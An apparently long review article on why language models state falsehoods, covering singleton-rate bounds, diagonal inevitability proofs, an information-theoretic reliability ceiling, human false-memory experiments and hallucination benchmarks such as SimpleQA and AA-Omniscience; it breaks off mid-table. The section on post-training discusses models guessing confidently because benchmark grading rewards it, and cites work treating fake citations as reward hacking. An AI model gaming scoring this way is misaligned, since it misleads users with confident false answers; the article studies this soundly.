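There is some evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, caution that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration on freely written statements, so the GPT-4 result supports the assumption only indirectly.

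### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is useful only where the misclassification rate is known to be high, as it is for arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict another person's.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question has an answer exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

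error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance in which facts the training data happens to include.

For birthdays, m is 364, so 2/m is about 0.5%. If 20% of the examples are singletons, the bound depends on the amount of data as follows.

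| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on the error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | none (below zero) |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error rate, though the model may still make errors. With large amounts of data, the bound approaches the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The 20% figure is illustrative and wasn't measured in a real training set.

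The singleton rate is a share of examples, so it can be much lower than the share of people who appear only once. If a million examples mention 200,000 people once each and 8,000 celebrities 100 times each, singletons are 20% of the examples, but 96% of the people appear only once. The error rate similarly weights each question by how often it comes up in the training distribution, so someone who asks mainly about people who rarely appear in print should expect an error rate far above 20%.

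The link between singletons and errors comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next example will be about something the training data doesn't contain. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. If one example is removed from the training data, the rest contains nothing about its subject exactly when that example is a singleton. The share of singletons is therefore a good estimate of the missing mass.

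The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects the missing mass to the classifier. Because the training data contains no information about the answer to an unseen question, the right answer can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. No classifier can beat a coin toss on such questions, so its misclassification rate is at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the theorem cancels that half.

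The supplement also proves that the bound is nearly as high as it can be. A simple calibrated program memorises every answer it has seen and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. With 100 million examples and 20% singletons, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. For each question, the program also outputs "I don't know" as often as the real text does, so adding such responses to the training text does not solve the problem. If half the texts about an obscure person's birthday say that it is unknown and half give the date, a calibrated model answers that it is unknown half the time and invents a date the other half.

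Kalai and Vempala had already found the connection with Turing's estimate in a simpler setting without questions or abstentions. Their example was posts about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts report something that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch posts a calibrated model generates should be made up.

### Spelling, references and letter counts

Language models rarely misspell words, although they learn spelling and birthdays through the same training. Correct spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to distinguish correct spellings from incorrect ones, and the misclassification rate is low. For national capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero because every capital appears many times in the text. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors in either case, and models make few.

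References to books and articles do not fit this account. Authors, journals and libraries all list the same publication, so few references should be singletons, yet language models are well known for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since the model's parameters must store much more than titles. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute these errors to a poor model, saying that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would. These are plausible guesses, but neither paper tests them.

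A poor model can make errors even when its training data contains all the information it needs. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If "He lost it" is equally common, the model gets half of these sentences wrong, however much text it trains on.

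Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounted letters in DEEPSEEK to a poor model, since a reasoning model gets the count right. The distinction between a poor model and a missing fact matters to the claim that prediction-trained models can never be reliable. A better model can fix the letter count without new facts, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday from text that doesn't contain it. A model can avoid that error only by looking up the date or abstaining.

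The papers also mention causes of false statements unrelated to singletons. A model may repeat falsehoods from its training text, or incorrectly answer an unusual question, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

### Base models and finished systems

The theorem allows a model to make no errors if δ is large, and post-training can make it large. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, while others claim that every language model must err. After post-training, a chatbot does not have to reproduce the statistics of text. For example, it can answer "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday, even though people who write about birthdays rarely say that.

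The theorem would also apply to a program that produced whole documents at once, as long as training fitted the program to the distribution of real text. Kalai and Vempala explain that the loss for a document is the sum of the losses for its tokens, so predicting whole documents and predicting next tokens are mathematically the same objective. The false statements covered by the theorem therefore result from fitting the distribution of text, not from predicting one token at a time. Writing in sequence may still cause additional errors, for example when a model begins a sentence that it cannot finish truthfully.

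Assuming error-free training text makes the result stronger, because it rules out the explanation that models only repeat other people's mistakes. With real text, one would expect more errors. Other assumptions are more of a problem. The theorem requires facts to be independent of each other, but in practice a person's first name or profession may hint at their year of birth. It also classifies each text as either valid or false, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

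### Experiments with singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the earlier version of the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

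The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the rule of thumb predicts twice as many false statements as the models made. The full bound allows the lower figure if the models were badly calibrated, and miscalibration did increase with the share of singletons. The singleton rate is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate without a measurement of calibration.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small Transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, models made fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating a small part of the training data. For the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts, so it wrote about uncertain ones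 less often.

This is the study's best evidence for the role of δ, because the researchers changed calibration while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Repeating facts is less promising as a remedy. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often. All four models are tiny by current standards. The article lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory. A replication by researchers with no connection to them would therefore be valuable.

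### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle remove most of these errors by teaching a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right therefore earns q points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever q is above zero, even at 1 in 365.

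A model that guesses the answers to 1,000 questions about birthdays it has never seen will get about 3 right and 997 wrong. It will still rank higher on accuracy than a model that abstains every time and scores 0. Similarly, OpenAI's o4-mini outranked the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and which models to release, so the scores can affect a model's behaviour even if it never trains on the tests. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing can still score better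 than abstaining when the search finds nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from how models are graded. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and incentives as causes but don't separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs.

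According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), learning from human feedback can also reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. If raters prefer a detailed but made-up answer to an admission of ignorance, new scoring rules for benchmarks will solve only part of the problem.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards can change how often models guess. The experiments used reinforcement learning with checkable answers and added a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This makes it more likely that incentives contribute to guessing, although it doesn't prove that public benchmarks caused the guessing in commercial models.

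### The objection that models cannot recognise their own ignorance

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a Transformer has to produce a continuation, so it has no option to stay silent. They also argue that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true, and that it has no internal state that corresponds to not knowing. On this view, better incentives could change the style of the output but not remove the cause of false statements.

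The argument about silence is weak, because a model can also continue a text with "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce those words, but they regard this as another language pattern that appears when a question resembles earlier ones that led to abstention. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model abstains more often on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

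Models abstain considerably more often on questions they would otherwise get wrong. A model that abstained on a random half of its questions would lose about half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Yet gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time and still got almost as many questions right as o4-mini, which hardly ever abstained. These are different models, so the comparison is rough. But Kalai and colleagues also had each of four models answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For every model, this removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Even if a model's probabilities are only statistics about text, as critics maintain, they can still help predict when it is likely to be wrong.

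Ackermann and Emanuilov base their own argument on a checker they call the Licensing Oracle, which compares each proposed answer with a structured database and makes the model abstain if the database doesn't support the answer. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, the checker let no false answers through. Without it, the model still gave false answers, even when prompting or fine-tuning gave it the option to abstain.

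The perfect score follows largely from the design, since a checker that passes only what a correct database confirms can't pass a falsehood. The result shows that an outside check can eliminate false answers in two narrow fields. The experiments with rewards for abstaining suggest that other methods can also reduce them.

The two sides also disagree less than the title "A Structural Rebuttal" implies. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect models to invent facts where the training data is sparse, which is where the singleton bound predicts such errors in base models. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that better grading would bring the error rate to zero. A model that has learned from examples to abstain may still fail to do so on a question unlike any of those examples, and the incentive argument does not rule this out.

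## What the proofs that errors are inevitable show

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not rule out a post-trained model that makes no errors. Other researchers have published proofs that apply to every possible language model, however it was trained. Some are based on what computer programs can compute, and one is based on how much a question reveals about its answer.

### The diagonal construction

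*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that accepts any string of text and always returns a string. The paper represents the truth as a function that gives each input exactly one correct output. By its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input. This is broader than the usual meaning, because even "I don't know" is wrong when the truth function gives a different output.

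The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The models and the possible questions are each numbered, and a table records every model's answer to every question. The proof then goes down the table's diagonal, making the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from model 2's, and so on. In this invented example, each correct answer is the diagonal answer plus one.

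| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 5 | **5** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 2 | **6** | 9 |
| Model 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | **3** |
| Truth | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, however long the list is. More training does not help, because each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model on the list. If the correct answer to question n is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models, model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong on every question from the second onwards, and so on, so every model is wrong infinitely often.

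A program can compute the truth only if a program can also produce the list. A program can list all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group. But no program can produce such a list for all programs that always finish. If one could, the diagonal truth would itself be a program that always finishes, so it would appear on the list and have to differ from itself. For models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore construct a separate truth for each one.

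*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that there can be one set of correct answers on which every computable model makes errors. No program can compute all of those answers, because a program that did would be a model without errors.

### What the construction leaves open

In the table, model 1 gets one of the four questions wrong and model 3 gets all four wrong. The theorem holds for both, and it would also hold for a model that made one mistake in a billion years of use. It proves that some error exists, but not how often errors occur.

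The construction also chooses the correct answers after the models have given theirs. "Paris" is a wrong answer in an imaginary world where Lyon is the capital of France, but that is no reason to doubt it in the real one. *Hallucination is Inevitable* includes a special case in which a model trains on comparisons from a ranking, such as a list of films in order of preference, and then has to compare two further films. The proof builds a ranking that puts those two films in the opposite order from the model's answer. If coin tosses had decided the ranking in advance, the model would get about half of such pairs right.

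Xu and colleagues apply the result to real models by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. This is reasonable if users may ask a model to compute any computable function. In that case, the proof rules out full reliability in sense 1 (being right on every question) when the set of questions is unrestricted. It does not show that a model gets any particular question that people actually ask wrong.

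They also list real tasks that models with limited running time fail at, with no need for an invented truth. One is to list every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet, which at n = 50 means more than a quadrillion strings. Another is to decide whether one statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") follows from another, which no program can do correctly in every case. A follow-up by Banerjee and colleagues, which Suzuki and colleagues discuss, uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop.

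These limits are real, but they have little to do with the errors users usually complain about. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for errors on problems that a model can compute. Giving someone's birthday takes no difficult computation, so the theory does not explain why models invent birthdays.

### The database and the calculator

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that errors are inevitable with the example of a question-and-answer database connected to a calculator. The system answers questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, solves arithmetic problems such as 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never makes a false statement.

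The diagonal proof doesn't contradict this, because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong output. Xu and colleagues drop this rule when they discuss practice, and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that any model that answers some question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The calculator would be wrong in a world where 3 + 8 is 12, but arithmetic is the same for all users, so this is no objection to the calculator.

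The counterexample shows that the diagonal proofs do not rule out sense 2, never asserting a falsehood. But the system avoids errors by covering very little, and someone has to make sure the database is correct, so it does not show that a fluent, general chatbot could do the same while still answering most questions.

The proofs also do not rule out sense 4, dependability after a check. A model and a checking program together form one larger program, so a diagonal construction can still produce a ground truth that the pair gets wrong. But a database compiled from the actual truth can supply information that the training examples lack. Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem does not apply to models with such outside knowledge, though they consider it an open problem whether this approach works at scale.

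### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Suzuki and colleagues address sense 3, an error rate below a stated bound, in their reply. They accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but they prove that the probability of a wrong answer can be made as small as one likes.

Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly gets infinitely many questions wrong, but the chance that a user asks one of those is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million.

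The proof uses a deliberately crude program called the Rote Memorizer. It stores each training question with its answer, returns the stored answer when the question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare under any fixed distribution of questions. With enough data, the program will probably have seen nearly all the short ones that people ask. The result needs three conditions:

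- The answers in the training data are acceptable. (It is essentially enough that the most frequent answer to each question is.)
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- There is enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs some information about how long questions tend to be.

The obvious weakness of the guarantee is that it requires more examples than there are possible questions up to a chosen length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, more than 800 trillion times the 50 trillion tokens of a large training set. Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can manage with much less data without assuming something about language. They present the program as a rebuttal rather than a recommendation, and conclude that the diagonal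 argument doesn't explain errors in practice, which must come from the data or the algorithm.

That conclusion is sound, though it gives no reason to expect any actual model to reach a low error rate. It also assumes a fixed distribution, which is unrealistic because new people are born and new books come out after training ends. A low average probability of error also protects ordinary users better than it protects against someone who searches for inputs that cause errors.

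If the Rote Memorizer returned "I don't know" instead of an empty string, and its training answers were true, it would make no false statements. It would then be much the same as the database in the counterexample.

### How much the input reveals

A model can also fail because the question does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar makes this idea precise in his July 2026 preprint with a quantity he calls the reliability ceiling:

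R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the input and Y is the right output. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures in bits how uncertain the right output is before anyone sees the input. Each bit of information halves a set of equally likely answers, so 4 answers amount to 2 bits of uncertainty and 1,024 amount to 10. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the input reduces the uncertainty. R* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves.

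Majumdar proves that the information a model's output carries about the right output, divided by the right output's entropy H(Y), cannot exceed R*. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which states that processing an input cannot add information about something beyond what the input already contains. A larger model or more training data cannot raise this limit.

He splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into information that someone could supply and ambiguity that nobody can remove. Suppose a user asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement, and identifying the right speech takes 10 bits, though a real speech would take far more. The request supplies 6 bits, so R* is 0.6. Facts about the colleague's career would supply another 3 and raise R* to 0.9. Nothing can raise it further, because the last bit depends on the audience's taste. Search engines, retrieved documents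 and clarifying questions help with the information that someone could supply.

For arithmetic, R* is 1 because each input has only one right answer, such as 408 for 17 × 24. A theorem can have many proofs, so the exact wording of a proof remains uncertain. But Majumdar counts outputs that do the same job, such as programs that pass the same tests, as one output. By that definition, formal proofs and fully specified programs also have an R* of 1.

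An R* of 1 means that the question determines the correct answer, but a model may still be unable to find it. Whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another depends only on the two statements, so R* is 1, yet no program can answer every such question correctly. Majumdar's claim that firms can directly automate such fully verifiable tasks is therefore too optimistic.

The definition is harder to apply to facts. Majumdar places factual questions among the tasks with missing information, but a question about Adam Kalai's birthday determines the date just as 17 × 24 determines 408. If Y is the true date, R* is 1 even for a model that has never seen the date. R* is lower only if the date itself is treated as uncertain, and what is uncertain depends on who is answering. This is hard to reconcile with Majumdar's claim that R* belongs to the task and not to the model.

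### Why R* is not a success rate

It is tempting to read an R* of 0.9 as 90% reliability, but the two can be far apart.

| Possible answers before the input | After the input | R* | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, equally likely | 2, equally likely | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1,024, equally likely | 2, equally likely | 0.9 | 50% |
| 1,024, equally likely | 32, equally likely | 0.5 | 3% |
| "No" 99%, "yes" 1% | No change | 0 | 99% |

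In the second row, the input supplies 9 of the 10 bits, but the model still has to guess at random between the last two answers. In the fourth, the input gives no information about the answer, yet a model that always says "no" is nearly always right. The quantity that R* limits doesn't measure correctness either. If a model answers every yes/no question wrong, its answers carry full information about the truth, since a listener could reverse them.

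Majumdar measures success separately, as the chance of an acceptable output, and derives a minimum failure rate from R*. For single-token answers, with one token for each possible answer, his formula gives a minimum of zero in the first two rows, where the best guess fails half the time. In the third row it gives 40%, but the best guess fails 97% of the time. The bound is correct in each case but too loose to predict error rates.

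He also looks for ceilings in benchmark results by checking whether the five best models have similar scores. On most writing benchmarks they do, and those scores are well below the maximum. On mathematics benchmarks where the top scores are similar, they are nearly perfect. This fits the theory, though graders who rarely give full marks for an essay would produce the same pattern.

When the input leaves several answers open and only one counts as right, a model that must answer will sometimes be wrong. This rules out sense 1 for such tasks. It also rules out sense 3 if the stated bound is lower than the failure rate of the best guess, which can't be determined from R* alone. Sense 2 remains possible because a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining or asking for the missing detail. Sense 4 remains possible where a checker has the missing information, but no checker can settle a matter of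 taste for everyone.

### Unbounded and bounded domains

Tasks also differ in how many kinds of failure they allow. In *The Architecture of Errors* (May 2026), Arbuzov and colleagues argue that across all possible tasks, tools and users, new kinds of failure keep appearing that need new remedies, so no finite set of remedies can keep the error rate low for every kind. Like the diagonal proofs, this is a worst-case result. The overall error rate could still be low, because most of the remaining kinds of failure could be extremely rare.

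They think reliability is achievable within a "patch", their term for a deployment in which the inputs, users, knowledge sources, rules and standard of acceptance stay fixed for a period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a patch, and reviewing contracts from several is a different one. Developers collect the failures in a patch, group them by kind and add a remedy for each kind, such as a calculator for arithmetic errors or a program that enforces the required format.

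This works only if failures repeat. The paper cites an analysis of 83 models on 35 datasets that sorted failures into 17 categories, and another in which two error types made up 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. The 86% figure is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks, because one of the two types is the assertion error, which in tests like these usually means only that the program returned a wrong result. Many different misunderstandings can produce that error, and no single remedy fixes them all. Arbuzov and colleagues warn that such labels are a noisy guide to the underlying causes.

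Finding rare kinds of failure also requires observing many failures. The paper assumes that the number of known kinds grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If it grows as fast as that limit allows, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many observed failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. Under the paper's approximate formula for a catalogue of 17 kinds, remedies for the 5 most common remove 57% of serious errors and remedies for 10 remove 81%. Removing 99% would take all 17. The finite catalogue is also an assumption. According to the paper, the missing test is to measure how fast new kinds appear within one fixed deployment.

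If the assumptions hold, a developer can, with patient work, make a model reliable in sense 3 within a narrow field, and in sense 4 if some of the remedies are outside checks. The result no longer holds when the field changes, for example when a law firm takes on clients in another country.

### Whether the limits apply to people

None of these limits depends on next-token prediction. The diagonal proofs apply to any program that answers questions, including a search engine or a chess computer, and Majumdar's ceiling applies equally to models that do not write in sequence. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more in a model than in a human speaker. Other limits do come from training, such as the bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data.

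The diagonal argument also applies to people. Given a person's answers to every question, we can define a set of correct answers that differs from theirs on at least one question. This holds even if the brain doesn't work like a computer, because computability matters only for showing that some program could compute the correct answers. People also cannot list a quadrillion strings or decide every question of logic, but we don't consider an accountant unreliable because of these limits.

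R* limits anyone who has only the same input. If a request leaves two readings equally likely, a person who has to choose between them will also be wrong half the time. But people often have more information. A doctor can examine the patient, and a colleague may remember what the client asked for last month. The highest accuracy possible for a model that sees only a typed question is then lower than for the person, even if the model makes perfect use of every word. Giving the model the patient's records or last month's emails would narrow that gap without changing how the model is trained.

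## Recall of facts: error rates of people and models

The proofs don't establish how often people and models make errors in practice. When people try to recall a fact, their memory can fail in two ways. Sometimes they have forgotten the fact, and they usually abstain by saying "I don't know" or leaving a gap. Other times they make an error because they recall something false and state it as a memory.

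### False memories of word lists

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott task is a standard psychological test of false recall that uses word lists. James Deese published the method in 1959, and Roediger and McDermott (1995) revived it in *Creating False Memories*. Each list contains words that people associate with one word missing from it. The list for "chair", for example, begins with table, sit, legs and seat.

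In the first experiment, 36 students at Rice University heard six lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered after each one. They had instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, but they also wrote the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. They wrote some other wrong word for 14% of the lists.

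The 40% is a share of lists. About 6% of the words the students wrote were false, since they wrote an average of 7.8 correct words per list (65% of 12) and roughly 0.5 wrong ones. They also left out 4.2 words per list, so forgetting was about eight times as common as false recall, even though Roediger and McDermott had picked the lists to produce false recall.

After the last list, the students took a recognition test. They saw a mix of old and new words and rated how sure they were that they had heard each one.

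| Word on the test | Judged as heard | Sure they had heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard in a list | 86% | 75% |
| The missing word | 84% | 58% |
| Weakly related to a list | 21% | close to 0 |
| Unrelated to any list | 2% | close to 0 |

The students' confidence was reliable for unrelated words but not for the missing words. They were sure they had heard more than half of the missing words, and they confidently rejected only 8%.

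In the second experiment, 30 students heard 16 lists of 15 words. They tried to recall half of the lists and did arithmetic after the others. They wrote down the missing word for 55% of the lists they tried to recall, and 47% of the words from the middle of those lists. On a later recognition test, they also sorted the words they accepted into those they remembered hearing, with details such as the speaker's voice or a neighbouring word, and those they only knew had been there. For lists they had tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing 72% of the missing words they accepted, the same proportion as for words they had actually heard.

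Trying to recall a list made false recognition more common. The students accepted 81% of the missing words from lists they had tried to recall and 72% from lists followed by arithmetic. One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she was the only one who never wrote one down. This hints that a warning helps, but it is only a single case. Roediger and McDermott replaced her results with another student's.

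These rates do not show how often people misremember in ordinary life. Deese's list for "butterfly" produced no false recall, and his results depended heavily on how readily the words on a list bring the missing word to mind. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce false memories and found large differences in how often they did.

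The task also tests memory of a recent event, not knowledge of the world. A student who wrongly remembers hearing "chair" has no false belief about chairs. The word-list rates measure neither confabulation nor people's confidence in wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Psychologists use "confabulation" for false accounts that people give without meaning to deceive, most strikingly after some brain injuries. The rates do show that healthy young adults, told not to guess, sometimes state a falsehood as confidently as they would report a real memory.

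### Short questions without search

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, asks about facts that few people would know, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Paid question-writers, called AI trainers, wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. They looked at four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI dropped the questions on which the two disagreed, leaving 4,326.

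SimpleQA uses questions selected to be hard for models, much as Roediger and McDermott chose word lists that mislead people. Models therefore score lower on SimpleQA than on the questions people usually ask.

OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions to find errors in the answer key. The automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues checked these 56 by hand.

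| Cause of the "wrong" mark | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The grader misjudged a right answer | 15 |
| The trainer's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or answer key was faulty | 28 |

Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between cities without specifying by road or by air. Others were on points where reputable sources disagree, or had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues put the test's own error rate at about 3%. A system that scores 97% may therefore have made no mistakes, and a gap of one or two points between two systems near the top means little.

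The models tested in 2024 scored far below that ceiling. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and 61% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, got 5% right and 20% wrong, and abstained on 75%. Haiku gave about a third as many wrong answers as GPT-4o, but when it did answer, it was wrong about 79% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy was consistently well below the confidence they stated. Asking the same question 100 times and measuring how often the most common answer came up gave a better indication of reliability. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, that frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

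### What AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a newer test that covers professional knowledge and tells models to abstain when unsure. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. To get questions that only an expert in the field could answer, they used a program to write questions from authoritative sources, then revise or remove those that were ambiguous or too easy.

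Models answer without search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The grading model counts "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. If the tested model replies that it is not certain, that counts as an abstention.

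The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Multiplying it by the share of questions the model did not get right gives the error rate across all questions. In November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 0.81 × 61 = 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

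Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the first version in October 2026. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gave about 68 − 46 = 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100. The table applies the same arithmetic to two models from the 2025 launch, with all figures rounded.

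| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 both give about 22 wrong answers per 100 test questions, but their hallucination rates are 26% and 69%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. Fable's rate is high because it has few such questions and guesses on most of them. It also answers far more of the test questions correctly than Haiku does.

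The table shows that how much a model knows does not determine how often it makes false statements. Fable knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon but makes over four times as many false statements. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, which means at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. But its net score is outside the top three, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

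GPT-5.5's published hallucination rate of 86% applies only to the 43% of questions the model did not get right. That makes about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 0.65 for every right one. The website Live in the Future misread the rate, dividing it by the model's accuracy of 57%, and concluded that the model gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one.

The 2025 and 2026 rows are not strictly comparable because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The newer models therefore did better on a harder set. Their scores are unlikely to come from memorised test questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on its published and private questions, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

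### Long answers with search

Web search makes short questions much easier for models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the maximum possible given the errors in the answer key. Their own test requires long, detailed answers with sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers to check.

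In the first three fields, the model must cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge takes up to five claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources, and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist as described or does not support the claim. In programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if the judge finds even one package or function that does not exist. The rates below are therefore shares of claims in the first three rows and shares of answers in the fourth. The last row averages all four fields.

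| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
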